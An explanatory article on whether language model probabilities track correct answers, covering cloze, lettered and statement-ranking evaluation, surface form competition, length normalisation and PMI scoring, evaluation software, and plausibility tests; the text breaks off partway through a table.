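# Can large language models tell plausible continuations from correct answers? Generation, selection and likelihood scoring in benchmarks

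## What is the difference between a plausible continuation and a correct answer?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and it can produce essays, code and answers to questions by repeating this computation. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. Training measures how well a model predicts what somebody wrote, which often but not always matches the correct answer on a benchmark. When the two differ, it is unclear what the benchmark score measures.

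Suppose a model is given the words "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.36. All the probabilities for this example, here and below, are invented, and the large models of 2026 get this question right. A plausible continuation is text that a reader would find natural after the given passage, whether or not it is true. Both cities are plausible continuations, but only Canberra is correct. The remaining 0.19 covers everything else that could follow, including "a planned city" and "smaller than Sydney", which are natural and true but don't identify the capital.

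### The probability of an answer

Models work on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

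An answer usually spans several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. Say that "Sydney" is a single token but "Canberra" is two, "Can" and "berra". If "Can" has probability 0.40, and "berra" has probability 0.90 once "Can" is in place, then "Canberra" has 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. For an answer y of m tokens after a text x:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

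Long products of numbers below one become tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. With natural logarithms, it is −0.80 for Sydney and −1.02 for Canberra, and a value nearer zero means a more probable answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used evaluation library computes it. The program appends the answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads off the probability of each answer token. The model generates no text, so an evaluator can score any string, including one the model would almost never produce. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by at most one, so long answers tend to score low. Many benchmarks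 therefore divide the log-likelihood by the answer's length, which is called length normalisation.

### What training rewards

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the model to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

Here p is the distribution of the text in the training data and p̂ is the model's own distribution. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to what people wrote, and it has no term for whether the text is true.

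Suppose that 70% of writers who begin the sentence about Australia go on to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and ignore all other endings. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because it leaves only 0.01 for Sydney. The loss is lowest when the model matches the 70/30 split, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability above 0.70 scores worse by this measure than one that matches the writers.

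The same example shows why the objective usually favours true answers. If most writers get the capital right, the most probable continuation is the right one, and greedy decoding will produce it every time. Accuracy does seem to depend heavily on frequency. On questions about films and songs, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that the best predictor of a model's accuracy was how often the subject and the right answer occur together in pretraining text, with partial correlations of up to 0.39. The pattern was weaker for the birthplaces of basketball players, where such pairs are rare.

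It is harder to establish whether the training objective favours true answers over false ones that appear equally often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, which amounts to no preference, since the false solutions were slightly shorter. The contrast held in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, which is far below commercial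 scale, though correct solutions did gain an advantage over one false rule of a different construction. If the pattern carries over to ordinary text, training is least likely to remove mistakes that everybody makes in the same way, such as the Sydney one.

Sydney also has the advantage of often appearing near the word "Australia", whatever the sentence means. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models tend to learn which words occur together rather than the relation between them. Its experiments use invented countries and capitals, and some of the training text places random other cities beside the true capital so that co-occurrence alone no longer identifies the answer.

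Clean data would not remove the problem either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. All three answers have the right form, which models learn well from training text, but nothing about a person predicts the date itself. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such patternless facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the data is true. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Minimising cross-entropy pushes it towards calibration.

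### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A model with only this training is called a base model. Given only a question, it may well continue with another question, as in a printed quiz. Developers can train it further to follow requests, aiming for a good response instead of a likely text, and the result is an instruction-tuned model. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

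Kalai and colleagues give an example of how a chain of thought can help. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, one. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters.

The kind of model also affects what a log-likelihood means. For a base model, it is an estimate of how often people would write that text. Kalai and colleagues point out that later training may move the probabilities away from this estimate. The same number from an instruction-tuned model is therefore harder to interpret. With a reasoning model, scoring "Canberra" directly after the question also skips the chain of reasoning that the model would normally write first.

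### Four ways to put one question

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with Canberra as the correct answer and Sydney as the distractor, or wrong option. Evaluators can put the question to a model in at least four ways.

| Method | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | The question, followed by one city; then the question again, followed by the other | The city with the higher log-likelihood |
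| Lettered scoring | The question and both options, marked A and B | The letter with the higher probability |
| Statement ranking | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and, separately, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | The sentence the model finds more probable |
| Free generation | The question, with or without the options | Whatever the model writes, once a grader has interpreted it |

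In cloze scoring, the model never sees the options together. This is close to what a base model does in training, but *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, points out that it fails on an option such as "none of the above", because the phrase refers to a list the model has not received. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) objected that the cloze score mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. PMI scoring is meant to separate the two by measuring how much the question raises an option's probability.

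Lettered scoring uses the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", so the wording of the options is no longer scored. But the model has to connect its choice with a label, which *OLMES* calls unnatural for pure next-token prediction. Biderman and colleagues call the method "MMLU-style", after a well-known benchmark, while *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares it with cloze scoring on 22 models, calls it "symbol-based". Cloze and lettered scoring differ both in whether the model receives the list of options and in whether the evaluator scores words or letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, include a hybrid that separates these differences by listing the options without letters and scoring their full text.

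Statement ranking does away with the question altogether. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, had a language model rewrite 88,910 multiple-choice questions as sets of declarative sentences, one per option. They then took the sentence with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a sentence s of m tokens, with log-likelihood log P(s), that is:

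$$\text{perplexity}(s) = e^{-\log P(s)/m}$$

Because it is an average, it already corrects for length. Sentence structure also affects the comparison. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the opening words are the same whichever city follows, so they don't affect the result. In "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the city comes first, so the comparison also reflects how often English sentences start with each city's name. Bondielli and colleagues partly guarded against this by keeping the sentences for each question similar, and a model that checked a sample found a shared template in 95% of cases.

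Free generation is the closest to how people use these systems and the hardest to grade. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "It's Canberra, though many people think it's Sydney", the answer is right, but a program that searches for city names finds both cities. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the code used to extract answers from the model's output, one cannot tell a wrong answer from a right answer in the wrong format.

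The choice of method often depends on what the model can do and whether its token probabilities are available. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and free generation for models that can follow instructions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) scores open models by log-likelihood but has closed models write a label, because the interfaces used for them did not provide token probabilities. It reports both sets of results in one table, but scoring methods can give different results for the same model, so some of the difference between open and closed models may come from the procedure. The term "log-likelihood" can also refer to different tests. In *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), it means a test that scores only the correct answer, with no distractors, and so doesn't produce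 an accuracy figure.

### Producing, selecting and verifying

The four methods draw on different abilities. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", generation means producing "Canberra" unaided, selection means choosing it from several candidates, and verification means judging whether a single candidate, such as "Sydney", is correct.

With the invented probabilities, the same model can generate a wrong answer and select the right one. Under greedy decoding it writes "Sydney", because its probability of 0.45 is higher than the 0.40 for "Can". If the benchmark instead uses cloze scoring and offers only Canberra and Perth, with Perth at 0.02, the model selects Canberra and is marked correct. Selection requires only that the right option outrank the others on the list, so the result depends on the choice of distractors, and guessing alone gets half of two-option questions right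 on average.

In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors ranked the correct solution above one sampled wrong solution in 87.4% of pairs, but it wrote a correct solution to only 52.8% of test problems. The two figures come from different sets of problems, and Krestnikov shows that the pairwise figure overstates the model's ability, because the model spreads its probability for errors over many wrong solutions while each pair includes only one of them.

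A model that verifies statements can wrongly reject a true one or wrongly accept a false one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the examples of rejecting "The capital of France is Paris" and accepting "The capital of France is London". A high raw score can hide the second kind of error. If only one in ten of the statements that users put forward is false, a model that accepts every statement is right 90% of the time, so a useful verifier has to score above 90%.

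Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying text as valid or invalid. This fits the intuition that verification is easier than generation, since a model that produces only valid answers must in effect have ruled out the invalid ones. But in their proof, a text is classified by whether the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model will answer sensibly when someone asks it in words whether a statement is valid.

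"Generation versus reasoning" is a loose label that people sometimes use for all this. Choosing Canberra over Perth by log-likelihood involves no written reasoning, only one run of the model per option. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is generation, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at it because it didn't write out the steps that DeepSeek-R1 did. Selection can need such steps too. For example, one question in Raimondi and colleagues' benchmark offers three candidate values for the gradient of a function of three variables, and the dependable way to choose is to work out the derivatives.

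## Why can the correct answer get a lower probability than a wrong one?

A wrong answer can be more probable than the correct one because many people write it, as with "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. A correct answer can also score lower because of its wording, even when the model has learned the fact. Cloze scoring measures the probability of one exact string, which depends partly on how many other ways there are to say the same thing, how long the string is, and how common it is in general.

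### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) uses an example from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. The question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person choosing among these four would pick "whirlpool bath", the only one that would work. A language model instead divides a total probability of 1 among all possible strings, including "bathtub", which isn't an option but is also a good answer and a much more common word. Any probability the model gives to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

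Suppose the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.35, "hot tub" 0.15, "a tub" 0.15, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle" 0.03 (again, invented numbers). It has put 0.66 on some kind of bath. But cloze scoring compares only the listed options, "whirlpool bath" at 0.01 and "puddle" at 0.03, so the model's answer counts as "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Different wordings of one answer share its probability, so the listed wording may score low. The effect favours options with few synonyms.

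They give a second example in which only the wording changes. When GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020) is asked for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as options, it gives "USA" the higher probability. If the first option is written as "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability. This would matter little in free generation, because a sensible grader would accept any of the usual names for the country.

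In principle there is a simple remedy, which Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, write as a formula. Let G(y) be the set of all strings that mean the same as option y. The evaluator adds up their probabilities after the question x and selects the option with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{z \in G(y)} P(z \mid x)$$

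In practice nobody can list every wording of an answer, so evaluators have relied on indirect corrections.

### Length and prior frequency

*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) illustrates the penalty for long answers with a question where "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three. The shorter length gives "moves" an advantage in the sum, independent of the question. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In the sentence pairs of *Under the Influence* (2026), which partly test grammar, "himself" takes two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns take one.

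Some strings are also more common than others, whatever the question. "I don't know" is a natural reply to almost anything, so it often gets a high probability. Different wordings of the same idea can also get different probabilities. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found that their models gave a higher probability to "speed of movement" than to "the rate of the motion", and to "Streak test" than to a description of how to do one.

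These causes often occur together. "Whirlpool bath" is longer and rarer than "cup", and has more common synonyms. We can't tell from its low score alone which of these is responsible, so several of the experiments below are hard to interpret.

### The three scoring rules

For an option y of m tokens after a question x, the usual scores are:

$$\text{summed}(y) = \log P(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{length-normalised}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{m}$$

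$$\text{PMI}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

Here P(y) is the option's probability without the question, so the PMI score is the logarithm of the factor by which the question multiplies that probability. Models give erratic estimates for text with no context, so Holtzman and colleagues replace the question with a short stock phrase, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:". They call this version domain conditional PMI, and all their PMI results below use it.

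The three rules can select three different options for one question. In this invented item, the highest score under each rule is in bold:

| Option | Tokens | Unconditional log-likelihood | Summed | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −4.2 | **−4.0** | −2.00 | 0.2 |
| B | 6 | −7.5 | −7.2 | **−1.20** | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | −14.0 | −9.0 | −2.25 | **5.0** |

Option A is about 150 times as probable as option C, since e⁵ is about 148. But including the question raises A's probability only slightly, while it raises C's by a factor of about 150. Option B scores highest on the average because each of its tokens is easy to predict. The table doesn't show which option is correct.

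Such disagreements are common. *Consistency Without Alignment* computed all three scores for its own test and reports that the rules selected the same option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time.

Length normalisation can also introduce a bias. In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a log-likelihood of −0.80 and "Canberra" −1.02. Dividing by the number of tokens leaves Sydney at −0.80 and moves Canberra to −0.51, so the correct answer wins. But it wins because "berra" is nearly certain after "Can", which has nothing to do with capitals. If the question asked for Australia's largest city and the log-likelihoods were the same, the division would wrongly favour Canberra over Sydney. *Consistency Without Alignment* rejects the per-token average because it replaces a bias towards short options with one towards predictable options.

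Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing an answer's score by its length often over-corrects and favours long answers. The paper proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which computes each option's probability under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. Across the paper's benchmarks, this method showed less length bias than either the summed or the length-normalised score, and it requires no additional runs of the model.

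PMI scoring stops different wordings of an answer from competing with each other, but it has another weakness. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an option which answers many questions has a high unconditional probability, so PMI gives it a low score even when it is correct. PMI also isn't guaranteed to select the option with the highest total probability over all its wordings.

### Why no rule wins everywhere

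Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 test sets, using models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families without any solved examples in the prompt. These models are now history. With the largest, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, PMI scoring was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16. The exceptions were large, as these accuracies in percent show:

| Benchmark | Summed | Length-normalised | PMI | Unconditional probability only |
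|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** | 10.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 | 43.5 |
| ARC Easy | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |

The last column shows a control in which the model receives the stock phrase without the question, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing would get about 25% on each benchmark.

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the control scores only 10.6%. The correct options tend to be less probable than the wrong ones before the question is considered, perhaps because they are longer or use rarer words. Subtracting the unconditional log-likelihood corrects for this and raises accuracy by almost 25 points over the summed score.

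HellaSwag asks which of several endings best continues a passage. A language model wrote the wrong endings, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as roughly on topic but strange in themselves. A strange ending is improbable with or without the passage, so unconditional probability is a useful clue, and the control that uses only this probability scores 43.5%. PMI scoring removes that clue. Length normalisation keeps it and reduces the penalty for long endings, which may be why length normalisation does so well.

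ARC Easy consists of school science questions that simple programs can answer by looking up text or counting which words occur together. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of its correct answers are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing. Here too, PMI scoring discards familiar wording as a clue to the right answer.

How well a scoring rule works depends partly on how the benchmark's options are worded. Correcting for length or familiarity helps when correct answers tend to be longer or less familiar than the distractors, but it removes useful evidence when they tend to be shorter or more familiar. An evaluator can't tell from the formula which case applies.

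Janeiro and colleagues later found the same ranking on ARC Easy. Their 1-billion-parameter model, which they trained on English text, got 71.6% with summed scores, 66.6% after dividing by the number of characters, 65.7% after dividing by the number of tokens and 61.2% with PMI. But with five solved examples in the prompt, summed scores and division by characters gave almost the same result, 72.3% and 72.4%. The best rule can change with the prompt as well as with the benchmark.

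The effect of correcting the scores can also change with the kind of model. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied PMI and length normalisation to models that take images as well as text. Both corrections raised accuracy on questions whose correct option was shorter and lowered it where the correct option was longer, so the average gains were small or negative. This is the reverse of the over-correction towards long answers that Oostermeijer describes.

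Summed scores need no length correction when all the options have the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests what models can report about the numerical precision they run at, uses options such as "16-bit" that share a format and token count. Few questions allow this, and options of equal length can still differ in how common they are.

### Reversing the question

Holtzman and colleagues argue that surface form competition is the main reason summed and length-normalised scores do worse than PMI. Their evidence comes from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a benchmark of two-option questions about cause and effect.

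One item begins "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Bars usually close at a fixed hour, so "it was 3 AM" is correct, but GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability. The log-likelihood of "it was 3 AM" is about −16. Changing it to "it was 3:30AM" lowers the log-likelihood to about −20, making the answer about 55 times less probable, although it explains why the bar closed just as well.

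To remove this effect, Holtzman and colleagues created COPA Flipped, which swaps cause and effect and replaces "because" with "so". The model receives "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator measures the probability of "the bar closed", then does the same for "It was crowded so". The flipped test therefore measures how probable each answer makes the context, instead of the reverse. Because the evaluator scores the same string each time, the two options no longer compete for probability.

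In this example, the flip gives the correct answer with either wording of the time. "The bar closed" has a log-likelihood of about −12 after both "It was 3 AM so" and "It was 3:30AM so", and it is less probable after "It was crowded so".

The flipped test is closely related to PMI scoring, because the definition of conditional probability gives:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

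The context x is the same for both options, so P(x) doesn't affect their order. Ranking options by PMI is therefore equivalent, in theory, to ranking them by how probable they make the context. On COPA Flipped, all three rules must select the same option, because the scored string has the same length and unconditional probability for both options.

If competition is what holds the summed score back, flipping the questions should raise it to about the level that PMI reaches on the original test. Holtzman and colleagues report these accuracies for GPT-2 (the four smallest models) and GPT-3:

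| Parameters | Summed, original COPA | PMI, original COPA | All three rules, COPA Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| 350 million | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| 760 million | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

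The prediction largely fails. Flipping raises the summed score for four models, leaves it unchanged for one and lowers it for three, including the largest, which drops from 85.2 to 83.6. That drop is only eight of COPA's 500 development questions and may be chance. But flipping adds an average of just 0.7 points across the eight models, while PMI scoring adds 2.9 on the original questions. PMI helps most at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and flipping doesn't raise the score at any of these sizes.

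Holtzman and colleagues' possible explanation is that the flipped test is harder for other reasons, since "so" and "because" aren't perfect opposites and the original sentences probably read more naturally. This added difficulty could hide a real benefit from removing competition, so the experiment can't measure how large that benefit is. Even a clear gain would have been ambiguous, because scoring the same string each time removes differences in length and prior frequency along with competition, and any of the three changes could have produced the gain. The bar example shows that two equally good answers can get very different scores, but it doesn't show that competition is the main cause of errors across the benchmark.

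### More probability on the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues approached the problem by measuring how large the effect of competition could possibly be. They add up the probabilities of the listed options and call the total the probability mass on answer choices. Whatever is left over is the most that unlisted wordings could have taken. Competition can't have changed the model's answer if:

$$1 - \text{mass on the options} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

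In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, which is still less than "whirlpool bath".

Showing the model the options is the obvious way to increase the probability it assigns to them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. They used three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with the options as running text, and the question with lettered options. For the first two they scored each option's full text, and for the third only its letter. The table gives results for four of the models on MMLU with one solved example in the prompt. Each cell shows accuracy, then the average probability mass on the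 options, both in percent.

| Model | Question only | Options as text | Options with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 33.9 / 2.5 | 30.8 / 71.4 | 27.3 / 97.9 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 38.5 / 4.4 | 38.1 / 80.1 | 41.2 / 98.7 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | 34.2 / 3.4 | 52.9 / 92.9 | 54.3 / 99.4 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 47.5 / 4.9 | 64.4 / 95.0 | 65.3 / 99.9 |

Showing the options raised the probability mass for every model, but accuracy also rose only for the two instruction-tuned models in the table. For Meta's OPT 30B, accuracy fell as the mass rose. Across all prompts and numbers of examples on MMLU, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy was −0.84 for OPT 30B and 0.98 for text-davinci-003.

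OPT 30B's accuracy on MMLU with letters was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and competition can't explain this. By the inequality above, competition could not have changed the model's answer on 78% of the questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the question-only prompt suits base models like this one because it is closest to their training.

A further test separated the effect of the options from that of the question. On average across the models, showing the MMLU options without any question raised the mass from 0% to 67%, while accuracy changed by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised the mass by another 3 points and accuracy by 12. The model thus gets the set of acceptable strings mainly from the options and uses the question mainly to rank them.

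These results don't show how much competition matters when the model sees only the question. With that prompt and one example, Wiegreffe and colleagues could rule out an effect for text-davinci-003 on less than 4% of MMLU questions. On the rest, the missing probability might belong to synonyms of the correct answer, synonyms of a distractor, or strings that aren't answers.

They confirmed that PMI scoring usually helps with question-only prompts, and the few exceptions were small. On MMLU, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 47.5% to 51.9% with these prompts but lowered it from 65.3% to 52.9% when the prompt included lettered options. They expected PMI to become less useful as instruction-tuned models spread.

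Recent evidence suggests that PMI also does worse as base models get larger. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of evaluation set-ups that differed in a single choice, such as the scoring rule. They measured how clearly the best model stood out from random guessing. On this measure, PMI did better in 66% of comparisons among models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% among models with 7 to 9 billion. Qian and colleagues treat the change as suggestive because they tested only three of the larger models.

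### Scoring several wordings

Janeiro and colleagues came closer to testing the original remedy of adding up the probabilities of all wordings. They had Claude paraphrase every option, so that each had up to six wordings, including the original. They then scored the options with English and Spanish models that they had trained from scratch, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct answer with its most probable wording, the smallest model's accuracy on ARC Easy rose by about 8 points. When they replaced only the distractors this way, it fell by about 12 points. They conclude that many errors under standard scoring are mismatches of phrasing. But the test favors whichever options are reworded, because an option with six chances at a high score will more often beat rivals with only one, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject.

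It is fairer to paraphrase every option. Janeiro and colleagues recommend scoring each by its single most probable wording, a method they call ParaEval, but they also report what happens when the probabilities of all the wordings are added together. This is the closest practical version of the formula from Wiegreffe and colleagues. For the English models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark and model size | Original wording | Sum over wordings |
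|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, 1 billion | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| ARC Challenge, 3 billion | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| ARC Challenge, 8 billion | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| HellaSwag, 3 billion | 49.4 | 46.6 |
| HellaSwag, 8 billion | 54.6 | 51.5 |

If competition mainly hurt correct answers, these numbers should go up. They do on ARC Challenge, the harder companion to ARC Easy, but they fall by about 3 points on HellaSwag at every size. Wrong options have unlisted wordings too. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that some wrong options had been easy to dismiss because they were badly phrased, and that paraphrasing fixed this. The test is only approximate because six wordings are a small sample. The paraphrases also had to include short forms, so part of any change may come from length.

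Wording has a clearer effect on comparisons between models. Janeiro and colleagues trained a second English model on the same documents after translating them into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept most of the content. On HellaSwag, the original model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1%, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference in ability. With ParaEval, they scored 41.5% and 42.7%. On ARC Easy, a gap of 2.3 points shrank to 0.1. The translation may have lost some information, but if that had caused the gaps, they should have remained when the scoring changed. Janeiro and colleagues found the same sensitivity to phrasing in larger open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

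### What evaluation software computes

Evaluation programs in 2025 and 2026 offer several corrections and leave the choice to the user. The current documentation of the library that Biderman and colleagues describe, lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, includes these measures:

| Name in the library | Score for each option |
|---|---|
| acc | Summed log-likelihood |
| acc_norm | Log-likelihood divided by the number of characters |
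| acc_bytes | Log-likelihood divided by the number of bytes |
| acc_mutual_info | Log-likelihood minus unconditional log-likelihood (PMI) |

The name "acc_norm" has not always meant the same thing. EleutherAI, the research group behind the library, defines it as division by bytes (the units in which computers store text) in an older explanation, *multiple choice normalization*. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, does too. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so dividing by bytes or by characters gives nearly identical results for English. Accented letters and other scripts take more bytes.

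The library doesn't offer division by tokens, although GPT-3's developers used it for most of their tests. EleutherAI left it out because two models that give every string the same probability could still get different scores if their tokenisers split the text differently. Lighteval, Hugging Face's rival program, does offer it. Its developers write in a code change, *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, that dividing by tokens worked better than the existing normalisation for most languages other than English. The same change added PMI scoring for tasks with unlikely answer strings. Lighteval's documentation, *Metric List*, recommends some form of length normalisation for accuracy based on log-likelihoods.

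The length corrections matter little in lettered scoring, where each option is a single character. When the options are words, the corrections can lower accuracy. *Evalita-LLM* reports a case where the answers differed slightly in length and acc_norm was unexpectedly lower than acc for most models.

Researchers also differ in how they choose among these measures. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) varies the rule by benchmark. It divides by the number of characters for ARC Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU, uses PMI for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and uses the plain sum for BLiMP, a test of grammar. *Consistency Without Alignment* fixed PMI as its main rule in advance. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) computes an uncorrected score, a length-normalised score and one that divides by the probability of a generic prompt, then reports whichever gives the best result. This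 uses the answer key to select the scoring rule, so it tends to give higher results than a rule fixed beforehand, even for the same model on the same questions.

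## Do a model's probabilities follow truth or only what is typical?

Language models nearly always give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher." The two sentences use the same words, so length and word choice can't explain the difference. Only the first describes something that can happen, but it also describes something common, so a model that had learned only which events are typical would rank the pair the same way. Separating the two explanations requires test items in which truth and typicality conflict. On such items, probability is weak or even misleading evidence of what is true or possible, although it is good evidence when the true option is also the typical one.

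### Pairs of plausible and implausible sentences

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences, one plausible and one implausible. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the plausible sentence the higher log-likelihood. Human judgments were correct if the plausible sentence had the higher average plausibility rating. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

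| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. (impossible) | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. (unlikely) | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. (unlikely) | 71–82% | 95% |

The probabilities clearly carry information about the world, even in models this small. The laptop pairs are easy because one general fact, that people buy things and not the reverse, settles them all. The nanny pairs are harder because both sentences describe possible events with the same words, so the model has to have learned who usually tutors whom. Instruction tuning made little difference to most of these scores. The largest change was Mistral's drop in accuracy on the nanny pairs, from 82% to 73%.

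In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues tested whether context changes the probabilities as it should. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." They used 100 items of this kind and measured the probability of the key word, "beak" in this example, and of the whole sentence. The table shows how often each comparison came out as expected.

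| Expected result | Key word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Without context, a normal sentence about a bird is more probable than the odd sentence about the girl | 90–98% | 90–94% |
| The odd sentence is more probable after the canary context than without context | 93–95% | 92–100% |
| The odd sentence is more probable after the canary context than after "Anna was definitely a very cute child." | 90–99% | 76–84% |

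The canary context almost always raises the probability of the whole sentence, but this means little if other contexts raise it too. In the last comparison, which is stricter, the score for the whole sentence does clearly worse than the score for the key word. Kauf and colleagues found that the models adjust quickly after a surprise. Once "beak" has appeared, the rest of the sentence is fairly easy to predict with or without a mention of a costume, so these later words dilute the difference at "beak". Methods that score whole sentences, such as statement ranking, can therefore lose information contained in the model's probabilities.

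### Impossible events with familiar words

In Kauf and colleagues' pairs, the plausible sentence is always the more typical one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated three properties that usually occur together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether its key word is related to the context. One set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

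| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
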